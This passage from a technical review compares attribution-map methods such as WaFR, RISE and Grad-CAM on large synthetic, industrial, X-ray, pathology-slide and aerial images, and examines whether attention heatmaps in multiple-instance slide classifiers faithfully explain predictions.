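Deletion with logarithmic steps cannot show whether maps become more faithful as images grow, because a wider view improves the score even for a perfect map. It therefore can't confirm the opposite trend that appears on Real-IAD, where the score improved with image size from .856 to .769 for Occlusion and from .864 to .718 for RISE (lower is better). Averaged over the four sizes, WaFR had the best score (.737), followed by RISE (.793).

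The 92 Real-IAD images show 35 physical objects photographed from several angles, so they are not 92 independent tests. Danese and colleagues repeated their analysis after grouping images of the same object, along with related images in the other collections. In 94 of the 99 comparisons in their main table of large images, the grouping did not change whether the result was statistically significant.

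### Tissue crops and equal numbers of forward passes

The methods normally use very different numbers of forward passes, which could explain some of these gaps. Danese and colleagues therefore gave the other methods about as many passes as WaFR, which averaged 175 to 224 on the synthetic scenes and 316 to 559 on the tissue crops. The table shows Pointing Game scores, which are approximate for the other methods because they come from subtracting the reported differences from WaFR's average.

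| Images | Method | 512 px | 1,024 px | 2,048 px | 4,096 px | 8,192 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | WaFR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic | RISE | .98 | .82 | .73 | .51 | .25 |
| Synthetic | HiPe | 1.00 | .55 | .50 | .31 | .04 |
| Synthetic | LIME | .35 | .42 | .47 | .46 | .49 |
| Synthetic | Occlusion | .47 | .27 | .24 | .12 | .01 |
| Tissue | WaFR | .57 | .62 | .64 | .58 | .52 |
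| Tissue | HiPe | .58 | .54 | .50 | .45 | .31 |
| Tissue | HSIC | .56 | .49 | .32 | .36 | .15 |
| Tissue | Occlusion | .55 | .48 | .37 | .33 | .29 |

On the synthetic scenes, WaFR scored at least .995 at every size. At 512 pixels, HiPe was slightly but significantly better (.999 against .996) and RISE was comparable, but by 8,192 pixels HiPe and RISE usually missed the target. LIME improved as images grew, perhaps because its regions follow edges in the image and so can fit a target more closely than a fixed grid does.

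At 512 pixels, the methods in the table perform almost equally on real tissue, and a clear gap appears only as the field of view widens. WaFR shows no clear trend in the Pointing Game. Its lowest score, .52 at 8,192 pixels, comes from only 20 crops and has a standard error of about .11. Its EPG, however, falls from .303 to .171.

The tissue results also mix image size with lesion size. A crop counts only if the whole lesion fits inside it, so the larger crops include lesions too big for the smaller ones. The best method pointed outside the lesion in more than a third of the crops at every size. Some of those misses may correctly show what the classifier used, since it can use tissue outside a pathologist's outline.

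More forward passes do not make a coarse map more accurate. Danese and colleagues increased the passes for RISE, HSIC and KernelSHAP from 512 to 2,048 on the 2,048-pixel versions of Real-IAD and the tissue crops, and the Pointing Game and EPG scores barely changed. HiPe divides regions as finely as WaFR and, with no limit on passes, used several times as many. It matched WaFR in local AUROC on all three real-image datasets, but its Pointing Game scores were lower (.619 against .821 on Real-IAD, and .442 against .584 on tissue).

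The colour used to fill hidden regions could also have favoured WaFR. Danese and colleagues tested Occlusion, KernelSHAP, RISE and HiPe with WaFR's fill. The four methods' EPG scores changed by only −.04 to +.06, so the fill does not explain WaFR's lead on that measure. The fill had a larger effect on RISE's Pointing Game score, which rose by .059 on a subset of 18 Real-IAD objects, to within .003 of WaFR's, but fell by .118 on tissue.

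### Four photographs in one image

GridPG is the only test in the study that uses ordinary photographs in inputs wider than 224 pixels. Each 448-pixel mosaic contains four ImageNet photographs at their standard size, so it resembles a wider view with three competing objects. Danese and colleagues built 500 mosaics for each network, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence.

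This test also gives exact scores for gradient-based and activation-based methods. Danese and colleagues treat these methods as reference points because the methods need access to the network's internals. The paper mostly shows these methods' results by image size as curves.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| WaFR | .915 | .896 |
| KernelSHAP | .872 | .817 |
| ShapBPT | .860 | .825 |
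| Grad-CAM | .816 | .769 |
| SmoothGrad | .548 | .417 |
| Saliency | .451 | .434 |
| Integrated Gradients | .429 | .395 |
| Grad-CAM++ | .427 | .392 |
| RISE | .277 | .284 |
| Random map | .250 | .250 |

Grad-CAM scored nearly as well as the best perturbation-based methods and needed only a single pass. Each photograph covers about 7 × 7 cells in ResNet-50's last layer, so the coarse grid is fine enough to pick out the right quadrant. Locating a small defect inside one photograph would be a much harder test. Grad-CAM++ did far worse, probably because it ignores negative derivatives and so keeps features that count against the explained category. RISE scored near chance because of the faint background in its maps, which affects this measure as it affects EPG.

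The mosaics are all the same size, so they cannot show a trend with image size. The pixel-gradient methods beat chance in images twice the standard width, but they put about half or more of their positive score on the wrong photographs.

### Where other methods beat WaFR

Danese and colleagues set WaFR's weights on ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide and did not adjust them for the larger images. They ran each of the other methods with its published settings, which other researchers had chosen for small images, so the comparison is partly a test of those settings.

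WaFR did not have the best score on every dataset and metric. On the tissue crops, Sobol and ShapBPT had a higher average local AUROC (.752 and .739, against WaFR's .684). PartitionSHAP also had a higher average EPG on the tissue crops (.244 against .220), but it was run only on the 512- and 1,024-pixel crops. WaFR's EPG on those crops was .035 higher than PartitionSHAP's, though the difference was not significant. RISE matched WaFR in local AUROC on both industrial collections, and Sobol had the best Deletion score on VisA.

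A method can work well despite a large increase in image size and then fail after one more doubling. RISE did particularly well on the synthetic scenes when it could use its usual 4,096 masks. At 4,096 pixels, its local AUROC for 32-pixel targets was .985 and .980 on two of the networks, marginally above WaFR's .984 and .978. At 8,192 pixels, on three other combinations of network and target, RISE scored .709, .702 and .934, while WaFR scored between .978 and .989.

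### An earlier test with known answers

Synthetic images have been used to test maps of large inputs since at least 2022, when Machiraju, Plevritis and Mallick published *A Dataset Generation Framework for Evaluating Megapixel Image Classifiers & their Explanations*. They wanted to check explanations of pathology classifiers, but knew of no dataset of images with more than a million pixels in which every relevant region was marked. They therefore generated greyscale images and inserted the features that distinguished two categories at known locations.

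Each of six image sets isolates one kind of difference between two categories, with about 100 training and 100 test images per set. In the simplest set, the objects are white in one category and black in the other. In another, only one category has dark circles inside its white objects. A seventh set contains the outlines of cells from 184 real lung tumours of two types.

Machiraju and colleagues varied the kind of difference, the network and the type of map, but not the image size. They compared VGG-19 with a version of VGG that has built-in attention. Both networks classified small patches. The researchers averaged the attributions in each patch, joined the patches into one map, and compared the patches that scored more than twice the average with the true regions. For the better type of map from each network, the table gives the F-measure, which combines the accuracy and completeness of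 the marked region.

| What differs between the categories | VGG-19 | VGG with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white objects | .475 | .609 |
| Lighter or darker greys | .000 | .585 |
| Outline of the objects | .000 | .627 |
| Black or white dots that form the objects | .000 | .691 |
| Dark circles inside the objects | .000 | .350 |
| Objects made of small copies | .000 | .664 |
| Cell patterns of two lung cancers | .000 | .390 |

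Machiraju and colleagues conclude that the network with attention identifies the relevant objects in all seven sets and that the standard network, VGG-19, fails in six. But the zeros probably exaggerate the difference. In those six sets, VGG-19's maps were apparently blank after thresholding because no patch was above twice the average. They have the worst possible value on a second measure of shape, which is the value the researchers gave to blank maps. Before thresholding, the two networks' saliency maps had almost the same average error in every set, for example .413 and .412 for the grey objects.

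VGG-19 was also a weaker classifier in several of the synthetic sets, where it recognised only about half of the object patches. However, it recognised more of the lung cancers than the network with attention did, and its maps were still blank. Classification accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of map quality. Since all the images were large and the networks saw only patches, the study cannot show whether image size caused any of the failures.

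### Does training at higher resolution improve maps?

In *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance*, Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of added detail by training a separate DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, on the same chest X-rays at widths of 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 pixels. The average AUROC for classifying 14 findings rose from .775 at the smallest size to .842 at the largest.

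They then made Grad-CAM maps, kept the areas above half the maximum and drew a box around each remaining region. A map counted as correct if one of its boxes had an IoU of at least 0.1 with the radiologists' box. The table shows the share of correct maps for five of the eight findings with boxes. Each width is the side of a square with the same area as the average box in a 1,024-pixel image.

| Finding | Width | Images | 64 px | 128 px | 256 px | 512 px | 1,024 px |
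|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 74 px | 18 | .000 | .000 | .000 | .278 | .611 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 184 px | 43 | .070 | .140 | .256 | .605 | .488 |
| Mass | 224 px | 20 | .100 | .150 | .500 | .550 | .600 |
| Fluid around the lung | 249 px | 30 | .233 | .200 | .600 | .833 | .567 |
| Enlarged heart | 429 px | 28 | .643 | .857 | .964 | .964 | .536 |

The smallest finding gained most from a larger input, while the largest did best at 256 and 512 pixels. Averaged over all eight findings, 512 pixels was the best size.

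Some of the zeros for nodules occur because the Grad-CAM grid is too coarse. With a stride of 32, each cell of a 128-pixel input covers a square 256 pixels wide in the 1,024-pixel original. Even if Grad-CAM marked only the correct cell, the IoU with an average nodule would be at most .08, which is below the threshold. For a 64-pixel input, the limit is .02. For a 256-pixel input, an IoU of .34 was possible, so the zero there is better evidence that the map was too broad or in the wrong place.

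Wollek and colleagues suspect that low resolution forces the network to use misleading clues. This fits the nodule classifier's result at 256 pixels, where it reached an AUROC of .761 without a single correct map. But the same result could also occur if the maps covered the right spot and spread too far around it.

The decline for enlarged hearts is also weak evidence about the classifier, whose AUROC was .906 at 256 pixels and .908 at 1,024. According to Wollek and colleagues, the high-resolution maps marked only parts of the correct region. A box must be about 136 pixels wide, or more than four cells at the largest image size, to reach an IoU of .1 with the average heart. A map that highlights one informative edge of the heart would fail this test, although its highest point might lie inside the radiologists' box.

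The nodule result is based on 18 images, of which 5 had a correct map at 512 pixels and 11 at 1,024. The grid, the detail and the trained weights also all change between the two sizes. Training another network on X-rays that were shrunk and then enlarged again could separate the effects of grid and detail.

### Newer studies of resolution

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of this account but does not repeat the experiment. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) pretrained a vision transformer on X-rays 224 to 512 pixels wide. Using 512 pixels instead of 224 raised classification AUROC by 3.3% to 35.8%, depending on the dataset. Training at high resolution from scratch failed, so the researchers started from the weights they had learned at 224 pixels. These gains may not mean that maps find the right region more often, because the 2023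 chest X-ray results show that classification and localisation can move in different directions.

Even 1,024-pixel images may be too small for typical nodules. In the X-rays used in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026), the median nodule is about 45 pixels wide at that size and the median calcification 28. With a stride of 32, they cover about 2 cells and 0.8 cells. The nodule would need an input about 1,460 pixels wide to meet the four-cell estimate of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues. Shrinking the X-ray to 224 pixels leaves the nodule 10 pixels wide and the calcification 6. *CLARiTy* (2025) also attributes the continuing difficulty with small nodules and masses to coarse feature maps.

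Scores can still be low on other medical images with small lesions. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compared maps with lesion outlines in 49 correctly classified retinal photographs. The map's highest point lay on a lesion in 6 images for Grad-CAM and 8 for HiResCAM.

The closest recent counterpart to the X-ray experiment comes from *RADIOlogy* (2026), which describes an industrial inspection system that detects defects and maps suspicious areas without any training on the task. The paper reports results on seven image collections with inputs from 224 to 672 pixels. AUROC for recognising defective images rose from 89.6% at 224 pixels to 93.0% at 512, then fell to 92.7% at 672. The maps were most accurate at 448 pixels.

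That average combines opposite trends. Higher resolution improved the maps for collections with fine detail, such as VisA, but made them significantly worse for collections of textures. The researchers suggest that each patch covers a smaller part of a larger input and so carries less information, and that this loss eventually outweighs the extra detail. These maps show where an image looks abnormal, rather than why a classifier gave a particular score, so the result may not transfer directly to attribution maps.

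### Ordinary photographs

Little of this evidence concerns everyday scenes. Of the 3,687 image–size pairs that Danese and colleagues used to study larger views, 73% are synthetic, 17% industrial and 10% pathology. The studies of added detail use X-rays and industrial images.

Most tests on ordinary photographs used images at or near the standard size. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) presents heatmaps for CLIP, a family of models trained on captioned images, and for a related model. It reports that the heatmaps were consistent between a model with 224-pixel inputs and one with 334-pixel inputs. This finding is based on example pictures, and the two models also differ in architecture and training. The vision-language tests on larger photographs gave only indirect evidence about the maps.

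Results from factories and laboratories may not carry over to everyday photographs. A defect on a terminal block has a fairly uniform background, and widening the view adds more of the same object, whereas a wider view of a street adds people, signs and vehicles, some of which may be real evidence for the category. COCO and Open Images, two large collections of everyday photographs with annotated objects, would allow the same test with nested squares, although most COCO images are only about 640 pixels wide.

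## What happens when an image is too large to process in one piece?

A whole-slide image is too large for a network to process at once, so software runs the network on tiles and combines the results into one score. Each tile is the size the network normally receives, which largely avoids the problems of oversized inputs. What an attribution map can show then depends mostly on how the software combines the tiles' results.

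### One score from thousands of tiles

Hospitals usually record whether a slide contains a tumour, but not which tiles show it. Multiple-instance learning (MIL) trains a classifier from such labels. It treats the slide as a bag and each tile as an instance. Under the basic assumption, which *An Aggregation of Aggregation Methods in Computational Pathology* (2022) sets out, a positive bag contains at least one positive instance, the "witness", and a negative bag contains none. If yₖ is 1 for a tumour tile and 0 for any other, the label of a slide with K tiles is

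y = max(y₁, …, y_K)

Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, divide a typical MIL classifier into three parts. An encoder turns each tile into a list of features, a pooling rule combines the tiles, and a final layer computes the slide's score. Their slides had about 10,500 tiles each on average. Four pooling rules matter here:

- Maximum pooling gives each tile a score sₖ and keeps only the highest.
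- Attention pooling computes a positive weight aₖ for each tile and averages the features with these weights, which add up to 1. ABMIL is the standard example.
- DSMIL, the main slide classifier that Danese and colleagues explain, uses both. One stream finds the highest-scoring tile, and the other weights every tile by how closely its features resemble that tile's. The slide's score is the average of the two streams.
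- TransMIL is a small transformer in which the tiles exchange information before a CLS token collects the result.

If the final layer after attention pooling is linear, the slide's score is a weighted average:

f = Σₖ aₖ sₖ

where sₖ is the score the classifier would give to a bag containing only tile k.

### How the pooling rule shapes the map

When a slide's score is the maximum of its tile scores, the gradient is zero for every tile except the highest-scoring one. On a slide with 200 tumour tiles, a gradient map therefore marks one of them and gives the other 199 the same value as healthy tissue. The map's highest point is in the right place, but its AUROC is only about .50. Hiding tiles one at a time does no better, because when the highest-scoring tile is hidden, the slide takes the score of the second-highest.

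Attention pooling passes a gradient to every tile. If eₖ is the raw attention value before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and hₖ stands for the tile's features, then

∂f/∂hₖ = aₖ · [∂sₖ/∂hₖ + (sₖ − f) · ∂eₖ/∂hₖ]

The weight aₖ multiplies the whole expression, so a gradient map tends to be strong where attention is strong. Hiding a single tile gives a different result. The remaining weights grow to fill the gap, and the score drops by

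Δₖ = aₖ (sₖ − f) / (1 − aₖ)

Suppose 100 tumour tiles share all the attention equally, and half score 5.1 and half 4.9, so the slide's score f is 5. Hiding a tile that scores 5.1 lowers f by .001, and hiding one that scores 4.9 raises it by .001. Healthy tiles get no attention, so hiding one changes nothing. Half of the tumour tiles therefore rank below every healthy tile, and the AUROC is .5, although the classifier relied on all 100 tumour tiles.

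This would explain a result that Danese and colleagues obtained with ABMIL on 10 tumour slides. Hiding each tile in turn took a median of 18,299 forward passes and gave an AUROC of .561, although the top-ranked tile was always a tumour tile. The classifier's own attention weights reached .995 in a single pass. WaFR, which hides large groups of tiles before it searches inside them, reached .939 with a median of 200 passes.

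### Results on whole slides

Danese and colleagues compared the methods using DSMIL on 45 CAMELYON16 tumour slides. They scored the methods by AUROC over tiles, and some methods did not finish every slide.

| Method | Needs access to the network's internals | Slides | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | yes | 45 | .994 |
| Grad-CAM | yes | 45 | .993 |
| WaFR | no | 45 | .949 |
| SmoothGrad | yes | 44 | .943 |
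| h-Shap | no | 31 | .922 |
| HSIC | no | 45 | .797 |
| KernelSHAP | no | 38 | .778 |
| LIME | no | 45 | .744 |
| Occlusion | no | 45 | .625 |
| RISE | no | 45 | .608 |
| Random map | no | 45 | .509 |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | 10 | .392 |

Saliency beat WaFR on 44 of the 45 slides, even though pixel gradients did poorly on the four-photograph mosaics. Tiling makes a slide's billion pixels less of an obstacle. The encoder processes each tile at its normal 224 pixels, so a larger slide only adds tiles, and one backward pass computes gradients for all of them. DSMIL's second stream passes gradients to every tile that resembles the highest-scoring one, which on these slides should mean most of the tumour. Scoring whole tiles probably also averages out much of the noise between neighbouring pixels.

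The AUROC uses background tiles only from a window around the tumour, so a near-perfect score does not rule out false peaks elsewhere on the slide. A deletion test supports the ranking, however. Danese and colleagues removed the highest-ranked tissue tiles, up to 10% of the total, and found that the average tumour probability was lower than with WaFR's ranking by .091 when they used Grad-CAM's and by .084 when they used Saliency's.

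Most perturbation-based methods hide regions that are far too large. Each cell of a 7 × 7 grid over the largest slide covers roughly 2,200 tiles, the area of a square 47 tiles wide, and all of them share one value. A micro-metastasis, at 0.2 to 2 millimetres, is about 2 to 18 tiles wide. Another difficulty is that 41 of the 45 slides have several separate tumour areas, so hiding one leaves the others visible. The top 5% of tissue tiles in WaFR's maps reached 52% of these areas on average, compared with 14% to 39% for the other perturbation-based methods.

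RISE scored low partly because it had too few forward passes. Danese and colleagues used only 256 masks when they ran it on slides. In a second comparison, where masks always covered whole tiles, RISE's score rose from .638 with 256 masks to .784 with 4,096. LIME and HSIC barely improved with extra passes.

In that comparison, h-Shap had an AUROC of .917 but a Pointing Game score of .02, while WaFR scored .949 and .89. A map can have a high AUROC and a low Pointing Game score if its highest values lie outside the window around the tumour, or if many tiles share the top value. Danese and colleagues do not say which happened.

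Some searches became impractical. ShapBPT would have needed about 1.8 terabytes of memory. HiPe took a median of 88,997 passes on 20 slides, and its longest run lasted 14 hours. On the 10 tumour slides in that set, HiPe's AUROC was .870 and WaFR's was .947, but the difference was not statistically significant.

WaFR's AUROC remained high on 35 slides from five other hospitals, at .948, although its Pointing Game score was lower, at .714. The AUROC still varied with lesion size, from .980 on slides whose largest lesion exceeded 2 millimetres to .918 on those with only micro-metastases.

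### Why did Integrated Gradients fail?

Danese and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with 50 steps from a black baseline, but they don't explain why it scored .392. The confidence interval for its difference from WaFR implies a true average between roughly .24 and .54, so the maps may have been at chance level rather than systematically wrong.

The pooling rule cannot be the whole cause, because Saliency used gradients from the same classifier and scored .994. The main difference is that Saliency takes the gradient at the real slide, while Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from dimmed versions of the slide, which are unlike anything the encoder was trained on. If a healthy tile scores highest in a dimmed version, DSMIL's second stream shifts its attention to similar healthy tiles, and the gradients shift with it. SmoothGrad fits this explanation because it averages gradients over noisy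 copies of the slide and also scored lower than Saliency.

The black baseline may also distort the attributions. Integrated Gradients multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which is small for dark pixels. Tumour tissue often has many densely packed, dark nuclei, so the multiplication could give higher attributions to the paler tissue around it.

Hense and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients can work on slides, using a baseline that set the tile features, rather than the pixels, to zero. They scored the maps with a version of Deletion that removes whole tiles (lower is better). For tumour detection with attention pooling, Integrated Gradients scored .62, attention .65 and a random order .94. With TransMIL, Integrated Gradients scored .88, against .95 for a random order, and on three harder tasks it was no better than random. Running it on DSMIL,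 once with a white baseline and once with a baseline in feature space, would help separate the possible causes.

### Costs with and without stored features

Encoding the tiles takes up most of a slide classifier's computation. Danese and colleagues encode each tile once, which takes a median of 37 seconds per slide, and store the features. WaFR hides a tile by filling it with an average colour, which leaves it nearly uniform. The classifier's filter for empty background usually discards such a tile, so hiding it amounts to removing it from the bag of tiles. Only the pooling rule and the final layer then have to run again. If each mask covers whole tiles, the score is exactly what the full classifier would give.

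| Method | Forward passes | Time with stored features | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 50 | 0.05 s | 5.2 min |
| WaFR | 178 | 1.06 s | 16 min |
| PartitionSHAP | 500 | 1.97 s | 53 min |
| LIME | 1,000 | 1.83 s | 1.1 h |
| HSIC | 4,096 | 3.71 s | 4.3 h |
| RISE | 4,096 | 4.73 s | 4.4 h |
| h-Shap | 24,151 | 21.9 s | 19 h |

The times with stored features are medians over 49 tumour slides. The times without stored features come from five other slides and, for every method except WaFR, are projected from 12 timed passes.

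With stored features, WaFR takes about 38 seconds and h-Shap about a minute, including the initial encoding, so speed matters little in choosing between them. But storing features requires access to the encoder's output. For a user who can only submit a slide and see the final score, the times in the last column apply, and WaFR finishes most of a day sooner because it needs fewer passes.

Discarding hidden tiles also affects some maps. Danese and colleagues repeated the test on 20 slides with the flat tiles kept in the bag. WaFR's maps barely changed, with rank correlations of at least .925 between the two versions. For Occlusion, the correlation fell as low as −.594 on one slide, where the ranking was largely reversed.

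### A tiled detector on aerial images

Object detectors also process large images in tiles. Danese and colleagues explained YOLO11x-OBB, a detector that divides aerial photographs into overlapping tiles 1,024 pixels wide. They used 20 photographs from the DOTA collection whose longer sides measured 4,654 to 7,297 pixels. Each photograph contained one to three objects of the explained category, with a median length of 124 pixels. They explained the detector's highest score for that category anywhere in the photograph, which is a maximum over tiles.

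| Method | AUROC | Pointing Game | EPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaFR | .975 | .720 | .533 |
| KernelSHAP | .938 | .020 | .031 |
| RISE | .927 | .250 | .005 |
| LIME | .800 | .467 | .009 |
| Grad-CAM | .720 | .050 | .008 |
| Integrated Gradients | .494 | .800 | .195 |

Integrated Gradients had the best Pointing Game score, though not significantly better than WaFR's, and its AUROC was no better than chance. Danese and colleagues attribute this to taking the maximum over the tiles. The gradient is zero outside the highest-scoring tile, so the map marks one object and gives any others the same zero score as the background.

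Missed objects can account for only part of the low AUROC. A map that marked every pixel of one object and left a second, equally large one at zero would still score .75, or .67 if it missed two such objects. Integrated Gradients also produces negative values, so many pixels of the object it found may have ranked below the untouched background. About 80% of its positive score fell outside the objects' boxes, as measured by EPG.

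Whether it should have marked the other objects is debatable. If the detector's top score came from one aeroplane, a faithful explanation of that score marks only that aeroplane. A user who wants to see every aeroplane can explain each detection separately or use a score that adds up the evidence.

### Are attention heatmaps faithful explanations?

Most studies of slide classifiers present attention weights, which the model already computes for each prediction, as the explanation. *MoEMambaMIL* (2026) gives the usual justification that its attention maps reflect each tile's contribution to the prediction because they come from the final pooling step, after all other processing. The maps also overlap with annotated regions at three magnifications.

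Hense and colleagues dispute this reading. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot separate evidence for a category from evidence against it. Their alternative, xMIL-LRP, passes the slide's score back through the network by relevance propagation and treats the attention weights as constants. For attention pooling with a linear final layer, four common ways to score a tile reduce to simple formulas (leaving out constants):

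| Method | Score of tile k |
|---|---|
| Attention | aₖ |
| xMIL-LRP | aₖ sₖ |
| Classify the tile alone | sₖ |
| Hide the tile | aₖ (sₖ − f) / (1 − aₖ) |

A tile with a weight of .3 and a score of −2 lowers the slide's score by .6. An attention map shows it as one of the most important tiles but doesn't show that it counted against the diagnosis. The xMIL-LRP scores add up to the slide's score, so they show the size and direction of each contribution.

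Hense and colleagues tested this with known answers by making bags of handwritten digits in which 4, 6 and 8 counted towards a category and 5, 7 and 9 counted against it. They measured how well each map ranked supporting digits at the top and opposing ones at the bottom. With attention pooling, the attention weights scored .45, barely above the .42 of a random map, while xMIL-LRP scored .91.

They then ran the tile-removal test on real slides, and lower scores are again better. The tasks were to detect tumours, distinguish two types of lung cancer, and predict an HPV infection or a TP53 gene mutation from the tissue's appearance.

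| Pooling | Map | Tumour | Lung cancer type | HPV | TP53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Random | .94 | .98 | .97 | .84 |
| Attention | Attention weights | .65 | .70 | .94 | .65 |
| Attention | Each tile alone | .61 | .42 | .78 | .34 |
| Attention | xMIL-LRP | .51 | .25 | .71 | .31 |
| TransMIL | Random | .95 | .98 | 1.00 | .94 |
| TransMIL | Attention rollout | .63 | .91 | .95 | .64 |
| TransMIL | Each tile alone | .42 | .53 | .92 | .73 |
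| TransMIL | xMIL-LRP | .29 | .45 | .75 | .24 |

Attention did worst on HPV, where it was not significantly better than a random order. One slide shows what attention can miss. The classifier wrongly called an infected tumour HPV-negative, and xMIL-LRP marked evidence for infection along the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist found densely packed immune cells at that border, a known sign of HPV. Classifying each tile separately did not help, because every tile scored between .95 and .97 for infection, although the whole slide scored close to 0.

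The results of Danese and colleagues do not contradict this. They tested attention only on tumour detection, where nearly all the evidence points the same way and a heavily weighted tile is nearly always a tumour tile. On that task, attention was faithful as well as accurate. Removing the tiles it ranked highest lowered the average tumour probability to .279, compared with .562 for the tiles WaFR ranked highest. Overlap with a tumour outline is therefore weak evidence that attention maps can be trusted in tasks such as predicting mutations, where no outline exists and an image can contain evidence both for and against the prediction.

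Attention maps can mislead even in tumour detection if the slide has no tumour. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) reports strong false-positive regions on such slides. A slide's attention weights must add up to 1 even if it contains nothing suspicious, and software then usually rescales them so that the highest weight on each slide becomes 1. As a result, every slide gets a bright spot, and colours can't be compared between slides.

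Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the critics. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) states that attention maps do not faithfully explain the classifier's decisions. In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) found that keeping only the tiles that attention selects lowered the classifier's Macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over categories, by .078, and that removing those tiles barely changed the prediction. The second finding is weaker evidence, because if a slide has hundreds of tumour tiles, removing the top few changes little even when the classifier used them.

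Attention maps can also be unstable. In *ASMIL*, Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) found that the attention of four MIL methods kept oscillating from one round of training to the next. Each map could still be faithful to the classifier at that point in training, but a researcher who hopes to discover a new biomarker from a heatmap needs a pattern that doesn't depend on when training stopped.

Several groups have changed the classifier to make its maps more trustworthy. *Additive MIL* makes the slide's score a sum of contributions from the tiles, which a map can show exactly. This constraint can reduce accuracy. In the digit test, Hense and colleagues measured a classification AUROC of .89 for the additive model and .97 for ordinary attention pooling. Li and Su train directly for evidence that is sufficient and necessary, and report a small average gain in accuracy across 81 combinations of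 model and dataset. *CAR-MIL* (2026) trains attention with counterfactual examples, and on synthetic data its weights matched the known evidence better than ABMIL's.

Researchers have not settled on how to use and check slide heatmaps. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) presents attention heatmaps only as qualitative evidence for pathologists to review. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) write that researchers have barely investigated whether slide heatmaps are valid, and propose a general framework for evaluating them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes xMIL-LRP as still limited to research use and recommends checking such maps against regions marked by experts, removal tests and other methods, including Integrated Gradients. Given how Integrated Gradients performed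 on DSMIL, disagreement with it would not show that a map is wrong.

Even a faithful heatmap doesn't show how the classifier combines its evidence. For example, two classifiers might mark the same tumour and immune cells, although one needs both to reach its diagnosis and the other needs only one. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how closely a classifier's behaviour follows rules that a person can read.
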